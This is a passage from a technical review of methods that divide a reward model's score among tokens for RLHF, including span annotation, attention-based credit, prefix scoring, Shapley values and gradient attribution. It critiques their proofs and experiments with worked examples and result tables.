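The result is sensible in this example, but it comes from the model's uncertainty and not from the translator, who marked the whole word. If a translator objected to a word to which the model assigned very high probability, the loss would mostly penalize less probable words in the same span. The annotation identifies the wrong span, but the credit within it is again inferred.

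Zhang and colleagues compared this method with DPO on pairs built from the same annotations. They added up the error scores in each translation and paired translations of the same sentence that had different totals, so DPO learned which translation was better but not where the errors were. They measured quality with two automatic metrics, MetricX (lower is better) and COMET (higher is better). For English–German, the span method scored 2.94 on MetricX against 3.79 for DPO, and 0.507 on COMET against 0.455. For Chinese–English, the MetricX scores did not differ significantly (4.09 against 4.07), but the span method scored much higher on COMET (0.277 against 0.113).

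Much of the improvement came from choosing which correct tokens to learn from. For English–German, adding the loss on error spans improved MetricX from 3.49 to 3.33. Ignoring the correct tokens after the first error then improved it to 2.94, a gain more than twice as large, although this step brought no gain for Chinese–English. No human judges compared the final translations, and the developers of MetricX had tuned it on annotations from the same two competitions.

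### Do annotators mark the same text?

The usual measures of agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, assume that two people label the same list of items. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that this rules out kappa for spans, because each annotator decides how many spans there are and where they begin. Researchers often use the F1 score instead, which combines the share of the first person's spans that match the second's with the share of the second's that match the first's. If two annotators mark four spans each and two of each person's spans match, F1 is 0.5.

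*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared independent annotations of the same translations. Even when two spans counted as matching if they shared at least one character, F1 was only 0.51 for the detailed MQM annotations from WMT's 2023 competition and 0.45 for a simpler scheme from 2025. F1 based on the number of shared characters was 0.43 for both. Annotators agreed more on major errors (0.45 in 2023 and 0.32 in 2025) than on minor ones (0.33 and 0.23).

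Annotators also rarely agreed that a text was free of errors. F1 for error-free passages was 0.10 for the 2023 data and 0.47 for 2025. This matters for training because Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both treat unmarked text as good, at least up to the first error, even though another annotator might well have marked it.

Personal reactions vary more. CH-Wang and colleagues had all four of their annotators mark the same 100 items. Agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible, while agreement on which response was better was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers point out that nobody had to mark everything, so an annotator might have accepted many of her colleagues' marks if asked, which is plausible but which they did not test.

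Two raters who mark different parts of a text may both be accurately reporting what they reacted to. One may have reacted to the greeting and the other to the digits, and an average over several annotators would then describe neither reaction. These figures all compare different people, so they don't show how reliably one person would mark the same text twice.

An annotator can also report her reaction correctly when she is wrong about the text. Kasner and colleagues asked screened crowdworkers to mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. The researchers later checked 108 of the marks and judged 49 correct and 31 incorrect. Most of the rest had the wrong category. These mistakes are a serious problem for finding errors, but less so for localisation, which does not depend on whether the rater is right.

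### Faults with no place in the text

The first Moon response leaves out the caveat, so a rater has no words to highlight for that omission. Kasner and colleagues list omissions and overall style among the things span annotation handles badly. Omissions are common, as three quarters of the answers in Wu and colleagues' data lacked some information.

To record omissions, Wu and colleagues had annotators mark the missing facts in the source passages. These marks gave no position in the answer, so they trained the completeness model on pairs of whole answers, with the same kind of loss as an ordinary reward model, and assigned the model's score to the final token. Translators can mark the untranslated words in the original text, but they agree less about omissions than about errors in general. Almaghout and colleagues report an F1 of 0.36 for omissions in the 2023 data and 0.20 for missing text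 in the 2025 data.

A rater who sees two responses side by side can mark an omission indirectly. The first Moon response lacks a caveat that the second includes, so she could highlight the caveat in the second as something she liked. CH-Wang and colleagues' interface allowed this, but their annotators marked few likes, and those likes were not used in the rewriting.

Tone, length and language belong to the response as a whole. In the 2023 translation data, agreement on where errors of register (the level of formality) occurred was 0.00. In the 2025 data, about 60 per cent of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators consistently gave these a score of zero, and their agreement on scores was above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the instructions told them to record the fault as a single error span, which did not identify particular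 words.

CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators about each response as a whole as well as about its spans, but the list of reasons for disliking a span still included "It ignores the instructions I gave" and "It feels generic or incomplete." An annotator who ticks one of these has to attach a general complaint to a particular passage. A method that lowers the probability of the words in that passage may then penalize text that was only an example of the problem.

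### Stated reasons and actual reasons

An annotator may sincerely explain her choice and still be wrong about what drove it. Chen and colleagues found that people's stated priorities barely predicted which responses they rated highly. This is some reason to doubt annotators' explanations, although a reason given for one span is more concrete than a general priority.

In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators marked spans, ticked reasons for them, and then chose a response after being instructed to think about their annotations. Marking may have changed the preference it was supposed to explain. An annotator who has just highlighted a wrong figure will probably give it more weight than she would have on a quick reading, when the greeting might have swayed her.

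The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of responses, compared with 419 for only choosing between them. The extra 36 seconds covered about ten spans and forty ticked reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators already have to work out their reasons to choose between long, difficult responses. Annotators may instead have ticked the boxes quickly, picking whichever reasons seemed to fit.

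AI suggestions raise a similar problem. Almaghout and colleagues report that Zouhar and colleagues found in 2025 that translation annotators marked 1.6 spans per passage with AI suggestions and 0.5 without. The suggestions helped annotators find more errors, but an error that a rater notices only after a suggestion cannot have influenced a choice she made before seeing it.

A direct test would be to edit the responses and ask the rater to choose again, as with the corrected Moon figure. Some edits would change spans she had marked, and others would change unmarked text of similar length. If the marks identify what drove her choice, editing the marked spans should change her mind much more often than editing the unmarked text. CH-Wang and colleagues' chains already contain suitable edits for disliked spans, but none of these studies asked annotators to choose again.

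## Does a reward model's attention show which words earned the score?

Few preference datasets include marked spans, so researchers often have only a trained reward model to work with. They can look for credit in its attention weights, which the model already computes when it scores a response. Chan and colleagues' method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), turns these weights into token rewards.

### What an attention weight is

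Most reward models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revises these vectors over a series of layers. In the attention step of a layer, each position collects information from other positions. The network computes a query $q_t$ for the position that is collecting, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each position it can collect from. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value goes into the mixture:

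$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention weight. The weights are positive and add up to one. If the scaled matches with three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

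A reward model calculates its score from the vector at the last token, so the attention weights from that position show which tokens it drew information from in each layer.

### From attention weights to token rewards

ABC takes the weights from the last token in the last layer, which Chan and colleagues consider the most relevant to the prediction, and averages them over the heads. It ignores the weights on the prompt and rescales the others so that they add up to one over the response. Each token's share of the score is its rescaled weight $\alpha_t$ times the score. A mixing parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1, unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO, sets how much of the score the method spreads in this way. The rest stays on the last token, $T$:

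$$\hat r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\, r(x,y) + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}(t=T)\, r(x,y).$$

Suppose a reward model with two heads gives "About 348,000 km from Earth" a score of 2, and half of its attention goes to the prompt. Here is the calculation with $\beta = 0.8$.

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Rescaled weight | Token reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| About | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
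| 348,000 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| km | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| from | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Earth | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| **Total** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.00 |

"Earth" gets 0.64 for its attention weight and another 0.40 for being the last token. The average also hides that the figure gets the most weight of any token in head 1 and the least in head 2.

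The method needs almost no extra computation, but the reward model and the language model must split text into the same tokens.

### Repairing the proof

To prove that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged, Chan and colleagues present it as potential-based shaping. Their potential is the part of the score handed out so far:

$$\Phi(s_t) = r(x,y)\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_i.$$

The potential rises by exactly one token's share at each step, as shaping requires. But a potential must have a single value for each unfinished text, and this one depends on the score and attention weights of the finished response. After "About", the model might write "348,000" or "384,000". If the response with "348,000" scores 2 and gives "About" a weight of 0.1, the potential after "About" is 0.2. If the response with "384,000" scores 3 with the same weight on "About", the potential there is 0.3.

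Chan and colleagues define the finished response as the one that the current language model would write from that point. There is only one such response if the model always picks its most probable token, and they suggest taking an average if it samples. Either way, the potential changes whenever training changes the model, whereas the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell compares all policies under one fixed potential. The potential also equals the whole score at the end of the response, when it should be zero.

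The conclusion still holds because ABC is total-preserving. The rescaled weights add up to one, so the token rewards add up to the original score:

$$\sum_t \hat r_t = \beta\, r(x,y)\sum_t \alpha_t + (1-\beta)\, r(x,y) = r(x,y).$$

The best policy therefore stays the same. *RUDDER* (2018), an earlier paper on redistributing delayed rewards, proves a similar result for more general decision processes. Chan and colleagues also describe a version that adds the shares on top of the full score. This doubles every total but leaves the ranking of models unchanged if there is no drift penalty.

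The sum also shows that the result doesn't depend on keeping some reward on the last token. The total is still the score at $\beta = 1$, where Chan and colleagues say their proposition would fail.

The rescaling, mentioned only in a footnote, is essential. Without it, adding the shares to the score would give our example a total of 3, or 1.5 times its score. A response that received 70 per cent of the attention, with the rest on the prompt, would get 1.7 times its score, so a model could earn more reward by writing text that attracts attention.

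The argument also holds only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, as they do in Chan and colleagues' experiments. If rewards lost 1 per cent of their value with each step, a reward on the last of 200 tokens would be worth about 14 per cent of the same reward on the first. Responses with high attention weights near the beginning would then have an advantage.

### Does attention do better than an even split?

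Chan and colleagues compared ABC with the usual sparse reward at the last token and with a uniform method that divides the score equally among all tokens. They kept the total reward and the PPO settings the same for all three methods within each task.

In the first task, GPT-2, a small language model, learned to write positive film reviews. The reward came from another GPT-2 trained to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, so this task used no preference labels. In the second, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, learned to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on 92,900 human comparisons of summaries. In the third, a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model learned to answer single questions from a public dataset of helpfulness preferences, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

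The table gives the average reward during training, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task | Attention (ABC) | Sparse reward | Uniform reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

Attention had a clear advantage only on film reviews, where ABC matched sparse training's highest reward in fewer than half the steps and a larger $\beta$ gave a higher reward. Chan and colleagues also tried attention weights from the language model that wrote the reviews, which does not compute the score. These did about as well as sparse reward, so the reward model's attention weights seem to have contained useful information.

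On summaries, attention-based reward scored 0.15 points higher than uniform reward, well within the margin of error. On dialogue it scored 0.11 points higher, and the intervals do not quite overlap, so this difference may be real. But uniform reward achieved 0.66 points of the 0.77-point improvement over sparse reward, so most of the benefit on dialogue came from giving the model some reward at every token, regardless of the word.

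Chan and colleagues found further evidence for this when they forced the review writer to produce texts of different lengths, up to 140–160 tokens. Sparse training became less stable as the texts grew longer and often lost a good policy it had already found, while uniform reward and both attention methods remained stable. Better settings might have stabilized some of the sparse runs, but the researchers did not search for them extensively.

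For dialogue, they also used an automatic judge to compare answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. It preferred the ABC model's answers over those of the sparse model 69.32 per cent of the time, with a margin of 1.62 points, but they did not include the uniform model in this test. Chan and colleagues suggest that ABC helped by making the value function more accurate, but an even split could do the same. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reran ABC in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. It again beat sparse reward on two datasets, but they had no uniform baseline either.

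A useful control would shuffle ABC's weights among the tokens of each response. This would keep the uneven reward sizes and change only which words received them. If training with the shuffled weights went equally well, the choice of words would not explain the improvement, even on film reviews.

### Good and bad words get the same sign

Like the shares in *S2T-RLHF*, attention weights are never negative, so every token in a response gets credit with the same sign as the score. Suppose the reward model scores "Great question! The Moon is 348,000 km from Earth" at 2 because the greeting raises the score more than the wrong figure lowers it. The greeting and the figure may both get a lot of attention, and ABC would then give both a positive reward.

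The attention step does contain information about whether a token raises or lowers the score. If the reward layer multiplies the last token's vector by weights $w$, and we ignore later processing in the network, token $i$ contributes $\alpha_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$ to the score through a single head. ABC uses $\alpha_i$ and discards $w \cdot v_i$, which can be negative. If "348,000" has an attention weight of 0.3 and a $w \cdot v_i$ of −4, and "Earth" has a weight of 0.4 and a $w \cdot v_i$ of 3, then "348,000" lowers the score by 1.2 and "Earth" raises it by 1.2. ABC would still give them rewards of the same sign, in a ratio of 3 to 4.

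Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that it is partly self-correcting, since a response with both good and bad passages should score close to zero and so have little effect on training. But preference labels do not determine where zero is. Suppose a response scores −1 and "348,000" has a weight of 0.3, so its share is −0.3. Adding 3 to every score changes no predicted preference, yet the share becomes +0.6. With a perfect value function, the added constant would cancel out of every advantage and do no harm in training. But someone using the shares to interpret the reward model would now conclude that "348,000" raised the score rather than lowered it.

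Chan and colleagues suggest that methods able to detect negative contributions, such as DeepLIFT, could give more informative rewards but would require more computation. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention a heuristic proxy for importance and replaces it with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, doubted that even the size of an attention weight shows which words mattered. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving them to different words should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top.

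On IMDb reviews, Jain and Wallace found a rank correlation of only about 0.30 between a word's attention weight and the effect of deleting it, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input was 0.37. The deletion and gradient measures generally agreed with each other considerably better. They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", with the same prediction.

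Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters trained alongside the rest of it, so replacing the weights by hand for one review does not produce another working model. They instead trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, and still found alternatives, though less extreme ones.

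They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On IMDb, this network achieved an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. The original weights therefore contained information about which words helped in judging sentiment. That fits ABC's success on film reviews, where a word such as "brilliant" usually signals praise whatever surrounds it. A wrong distance to the Moon is a harder case, because "348,000" is wrong only in context.

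Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether we want a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. Credit assignment needs a faithful one. If a response gave the distance to the Moon as 348,000 km instead of about 384,000 km, a heat map that highlighted the wrong number would look plausible even if the reward model had based its score on the greeting. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone who wants faithful importance weights would use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. ABC uses attention because it takes little extra computation.

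Transformers add a further difficulty because, by the last layer, the vector at each position can contain information from all the text before it. The vector at "Earth" may encode that "348,000" is wrong. A high weight on "Earth" shows that information from that position reached the last token, but that information may be about the number. Jain and Wallace suspected that similar mixing explained the weak correlations in their recurrent networks, and they found much stronger correlations in a simple model that did not mix words.

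### Evidence from judges and reward models

More recent work on preference judgments gives further reason for caution about using attention to identify which words earned the score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, asked 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models to choose between two responses, and recorded the last-layer attention from the token that gave the verdict. In one model, the first token of a response received 12.55 per cent of the attention. The responses averaged about 250 tokens, so an equal share would have been 0.4 per cent.

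Researchers use the term "attention sink" for this tendency of early tokens to attract attention regardless of their content. In the Moon example, a sink could make "Great" look decisive because it comes first. Huang and colleagues inspected these early tokens, found that they usually belonged to unimportant opening phrases, and reset the first token's weight to the average. After this correction, seven of the ten tokens with the highest average weights in that model were still words of judgment such as "True", "No" and "Negative". Such words may well settle which answer to a yes-or-no question is better, but they might also attract attention because the model was prompted for a verdict. A trained reward model isn't prompted for one and could behave differently.

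In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two trained reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, each with 8 billion parameters. Each model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's final vector, so Nadaf could calculate how much each of 64 components contributed directly to the score. The components were the attention step and the feed-forward step (which processes each position separately) in each of 32 layers. Nadaf then replaced each component's output with its output for the other response in the pair and measured how much the score changed.

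Components that contributed more to the score directly did not tend to change it more when replaced. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork-Reward comparison, the last feed-forward step made the largest direct contribution, 5.60 points, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the first feed-forward step changed the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf attributes this to the order of the layers: other paths through the network can compensate for a late component, but later layers cannot recover what an early one has lost.

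This experiment used only three pairs per model and tested components, not tokens. It is relevant to ABC because ABC also uses a reading near the end of the network as a guide to what caused the score. Nadaf's other results suggest that the last layer may be a poor place to take that reading. Across about 695 pairs, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses typically reached half its final size about 90 per cent of the way through Skywork-Reward's layers. In ArmoRM, the average point was between 64 and 78 per cent of the way through, depending on the kind of pair. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which assigns credit in mathematical reasoning, instead uses attention from the middle third of the layers.

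None of these experiments compares attention with what a rater reacted to. Koo and colleagues say that attention often fails to match the features people consider relevant, but their evidence is a single response coloured by reward. There, almost every method they tried, including those that used attention, still gave weight to the final token. They suspect this is because the reward model learned to produce its score at that token. If so, the weight comes from how engineers build reward models and isn't evidence of what the rater reacted to.

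## Can a score be divided by removing words or scoring partial responses?

Attention weights show where a reward model collects information, but not whether that information raised or lowered the score. Changing the text and rescoring it tests this more directly. Researchers have tried scoring progressively longer portions of the response, removing segments in many combinations, and estimating how the score would change if a meaningless token replaced each word.

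These procedures can disagree even about a very short response. Take one with three segments:

- A: "The Moon is 384,000 km from Earth."
- B: "It is bigger than Earth."
- C: "Sorry, it is smaller than Earth."

Suppose the reward model gives these scores when we keep only some of the segments, in their original order:

| Segments kept | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
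| Score | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Prefix differences credit each segment with the change in score when the model adds that segment. A raises the score from 0 to 2, B lowers it to 0, and C brings it back to 2, so the credits are 2, −2 and 2. C gets two points for repairing the damage that B did, and the credits for a mistake and its correction sum to zero.

Leave-one-out credit measures how much the score drops when one segment is deleted from the finished response. Deleting A lowers the score by two points. Deleting B doesn't change it, because C already cancels B. Deleting C lowers it by two points, because the false claim in B then stands uncorrected. The credits of 2, 0 and 2 are each correct for a single deletion, but they add up to 4, twice the score.

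Shapley values average a segment's effect over every order in which we could add the segments. The order of the text itself never changes.

| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B, C | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **11/6** | **−2/3** | **5/6** |

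The averages add up to 2. The −2/3 for B averages over cases where the correction is already there and cases where it isn't.

The false claim therefore has a credit of −2, 0 or −2/3, depending on the comparison, and all three values are correctly calculated from the same eight scores. Anyone who reports "the credit of B" has to say which comparison they made.

### Scoring the response as it grows

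Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RED*, use prefix differences. (*S2T-RLHF* also cites R3HF, a 2024 paper by some of the same researchers and apparently an earlier version of this one.) RED applies the reward model's final layer to the vector at every token, not only the last, and takes the difference between neighbouring scores:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

Scoring every prefix of a response with a causal transformer requires no new training and almost no extra computation. The vector at each position depends only on the text up to that position, so one pass over a 200-token response gives all 200 prefix scores.

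When we add up the token rewards, every intermediate score cancels:

$$\sum_t \tilde r_t = R(x,y) - R(x,\varnothing),$$

where $R(x,\varnothing)$ is the score of the prompt with no response. The redistribution is not strictly total-preserving, but every response to a given prompt loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Li and colleagues describe the rewards as depending on more than the current state. In the token-level process, however, the state already contains all the earlier text. RED is therefore ordinary potential-based shaping, with the prefix score as the potential of each unfinished text. Unlike the potential in ABC, it stays fixed throughout training.

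The formula also suggests why RED might speed up learning. The rewards from token $t$ onwards add up to the final score minus the score of the text before $t$, so the prefix score acts as a value function. If each prefix score equalled the average final score of the model's continuations, RED's token rewards would be exact advantages.

Li and colleagues compared RED with ordinary PPO and with ABC on Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers to chat prompts, and on the Reddit summaries that Chan and colleagues also used. The table gives average test scores from the reward model.

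| Task | Language model | Ordinary PPO | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nectar | LLaMA-7B | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Nectar | Llama 3 8B | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| Nectar | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.155 | – | 4.504 |
| Summaries | LLaMA-7B | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Summaries | Llama 3 8B | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.623 | – | 1.668 |

RED scored highest every time, although its margin on summaries was sometimes tiny. ABC did worse than ordinary PPO in all four settings tested. This contradicts Chan and colleagues' results and suggests that these comparisons depend heavily on the implementation.

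GPT-4 also compared the resulting answers. On Nectar with LLaMA-7B, it rated RED's answer better than ordinary PPO's in 33.0 per cent of cases and worse in 19.5 per cent, with ties in the rest. On summaries with Llama 3, the figures were 51.5 and 46.0 per cent. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons each, and chance could easily produce the gap on summaries. GPT-4 also produced the rankings in Nectar, according to the paper's appendix, so it is not an independent judge on that dataset. The RED model also moved further from the reference model early in training, so part of its higher reward may come from larger updates.

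Two further experiments bear on whether the placement of the rewards matters. In one, Li and colleagues spread the missing prompt score evenly over the tokens so that the total matched the original score. By the shaping argument, this should not change the best policy or any exact advantage, yet the LLaMA-7B score on Nectar fell from 3.475 to 2.772. That is still well above ordinary PPO's score, but a third of the gain over PPO was lost.

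In the other experiment, they added random noise to each token's reward, then adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total unchanged. Even when the noise varied as much as the rewards, RED beat sparse reward. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that an imperfect redistribution can work well. But random errors largely average out over thousands of responses, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a consistent error, such as always rewarding the model for correcting a mistake it should not have made.

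Li and colleagues also asked 20 people to judge token rewards in ten examples each, and 97 per cent of the judgements were "reasonable". The participants could answer only "reasonable" or "not reasonable", judged only the most important words, and saw no random rewards for comparison. A person who sees a high reward on "Yes" in a correct answer to a yes-or-no question will probably find it reasonable, regardless of what the reward model responded to.

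### Removing segments in every combination

*SCAR* applies Shapley values to the reward model's score. If a response has $N$ segments and $v(S)$ is the score when only the set $S$ remains, the credit of segment $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in $S$ come before $i$. Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four conditions: the credits add up to the total, segments with identical effects get identical credit, a segment that never changes the score gets none, and when two scores are added, each segment's credit is the sum of its credits for the separate scores. These conditions define fairness between segments and don't depend on what a rater noticed.

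*SCAR* defines the score of an empty response as zero, so its credits must add up to the response's full score. This makes their signs partly arbitrary, as in ABC. If we add 3 to every score in the Moon example except the empty one, each segment's Shapley value rises by 1, and the false claim gets a credit of +1/3. Using the reward model's own score for an empty response would remove the problem. The credits would then add up to the full score minus the empty response's score, much as in RED.

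Computing exact Shapley values for $N$ segments takes $2^N$ scores, which is eight for three segments but more than a million for twenty. *SCAR* reduces this number in two ways. It uses single tokens as segments for very short responses, grammatical phrases for medium ones and whole sentences for long ones. It also replaces Shapley values with Owen values. To compute a segment's Owen value, it arranges the segments in groups and includes or removes each of the other groups as a whole. The number of scores then grows with the square of $N$.

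The grouping affects the credit. In the Moon example, grouping B with C gives A, B and C credits of 2, −3/4 and 3/4, while grouping A with B gives them 7/4, −3/4 and 1. A parser rather than a rater chooses the grouping, and so determines which of these credits the language model trains on.

Each segment's credit goes to its last token, and a mixing parameter can leave part of the score at the end of the response. The experiments covered film reviews, Reddit summaries and single-turn dialogue. The table shows average scores on test prompts over five runs.

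| Task | Sparse reward | Uniform reward | *SCAR* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Unlike the results for attention, these show a clear lead over an even split on all three tasks, which is reasonable evidence that the division contains information about the reward model that training can use. Automatic judges also favoured *SCAR*, though less strongly. They preferred its summaries to those from sparse training in 61.2 per cent of cases and its dialogue answers in 56.3 per cent. They did not compare it with uniform reward.

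One published example shows a kind of credit that attention cannot give. GPT-2 completed a film review by writing that some scenes were "disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "powerful and moving story". *SCAR* gave "moving" a credit of 4.0, "powerful" 2.2, and parts of the first phrase negative credit. ABC put most of its weight near the final full stop. The score came from a sentiment classifier, and a fragment such as "powerful … moving" still sounds positive with words missing. Scoring fragments is less informative when the quality of an answer depends on how its parts connect.

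The extra scoring makes each training step slower. *S2T-RLHF* measured 11.67 seconds per step for standard RLHF, 13.24 for ABC and 26.98 for *SCAR*. *SCAR* also plots reward against computing time on summarization, with one run per method. Its method earned less reward per hour than ABC when the segments were single tokens, but overtook the alternatives when they were phrases, despite its slower steps.

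### Estimating replacements from a gradient

Wu, Tan and colleagues start from leave-one-out credit in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*. Their method, process-to-token attribution (P2T), bases a word's credit on how far the score would fall if a padding token replaced that word. Padding tokens normally fill unused space in a batch of texts and carry no meaning.

Doing this for every word would take one run of the reward model per token. P2T estimates all the replacements together. A network represents each token at its input by a list of numbers, the embedding $e_i$, and the gradient tells us how quickly the score changes as those numbers change. If $e_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the padding token, then

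$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every token. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the actual word and the padding token. If the score climbs from 0 at the padding token to 2 at the actual word but levels off near the word, the slope there is zero and the word gets no credit, even though replacing it with padding would lower the score by two points. A second version, based on integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two. It raised average accuracy in the reported tests from 52.6 to 53.8 per cent but needs more passes.

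P2T then turns these influences into token rewards:

$$\hat r_i = R + \omega R\,\frac{\exp(I_i)}{\sum_j \exp(I_j)}.$$

The fractions are positive and sum to one across the $N$ tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues state that the token rewards add up to the original score, but by this formula they add up to $(N+\omega)R$. If the three Moon segments are treated as tokens and $\omega$ is set to their default of 0.6, leave-one-out influences of 2, 0 and 2 produce rewards of 2.56, 2.08 and 2.56, which add up to 7.2 rather than the original score of 2.

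The formula also discards the sign of the influence, so a token with an influence of −5 still gets a positive reward whenever the whole score is positive. A negative score is worse because it can make the formula penalize a correct answer more than a false claim. Subtracting 3 from all eight Moon scores changes neither the preferences nor the influences, but the full response then scores −1. The rewards become −1.28, −1.04 and −1.28, with the heavier penalty on the correct answer.

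Wu, Tan and colleagues multiply these rewards by 0.1 or 1.0, depending on the model, and add them directly to each token's GRPO advantage instead of using them as ordinary rewards. The guarantee for total-preserving methods therefore wouldn't apply even if they added up to the right total.

The experiments cover mathematical reasoning, programming and questions about images. The scores come from process reward models, which rate individual steps of a solution and are not trained on preferences between whole responses. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 26.8 per cent before training, 45.6 per cent after GRPO with a reward for correct final answers, and 51.9 per cent with P2T added.

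Part of that gain comes from adding step scores, before they are divided over tokens. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 48.0 per cent with final-answer rewards, 50.6 with step scores added, and 53.8 with those scores divided over tokens, so a little over half of the improvement came with the division. Benchmark accuracy can't establish Wu, Tan and colleagues' claim that P2T identifies the specific tokens behind a failure. The same gradient could also behave differently in a reward model trained on preferences.

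### Dividing by sentence first

*S2T-RLHF*, from July 2026, argues against splitting a score into very small pieces. Raters tend to judge claims, instructions and tone, which occupy whole sentences. A reward model's score is also noisy, and splitting it finely may give the noise more influence over individual tokens. The method therefore divides the score among sentences first and makes only limited adjustments within them.

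*S2T-RLHF* estimates how much a sentence matters by scoring up to three copies of the response, each with one word deleted from that sentence, preferably a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. It records how much each deletion changes the score and the sentence's embedding, then fits an influence vector that predicts the score change from the embedding change. The vector has far more entries than there are measurements, so the fit relies on a penalty that favours small values.

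A rule borrowed from bargaining theory turns the influence vectors into shares. If $v_i$ is the vector for sentence $i$ and $M_{ij}$ is the product $v_i^\top v_j$, the method looks for positive numbers $\beta_i$ such that

$$(M\beta)_i = \frac{1}{\beta_i},$$

and gives each sentence a share proportional to $(M\beta)_i$. When the vectors are at right angles to one another, the solution is simple: each share is proportional to the length of the sentence's vector. Two sentences with lengths 3 and 1 get 75 and 25 per cent of the score.

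A sentence's vector is just as long when its words strongly lower the score as when they strongly raise it, so a damaging sentence can receive the largest share of a positive reward. The method measures whether each deletion raises or lowers the score, but in this simple case it loses that information before assigning credit.

Within each sentence, a small network gives every token a positive weight, and the weights add up to one. The network trains alongside the language model without token labels, and its objective does not measure whether a token contributed to the score. In the loss as printed, when the advantage is positive, the network minimizes the loss by putting the weight on tokens to which the language model already assigns high probability.

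On paper, the method preserves the total. The sentence shares add up to the score, and the token shares add up to the sentence's share. Training does something else. It multiplies the whole response's advantage by a factor for each token:

$$A_t = A\,\Big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\Big)\Big].$$

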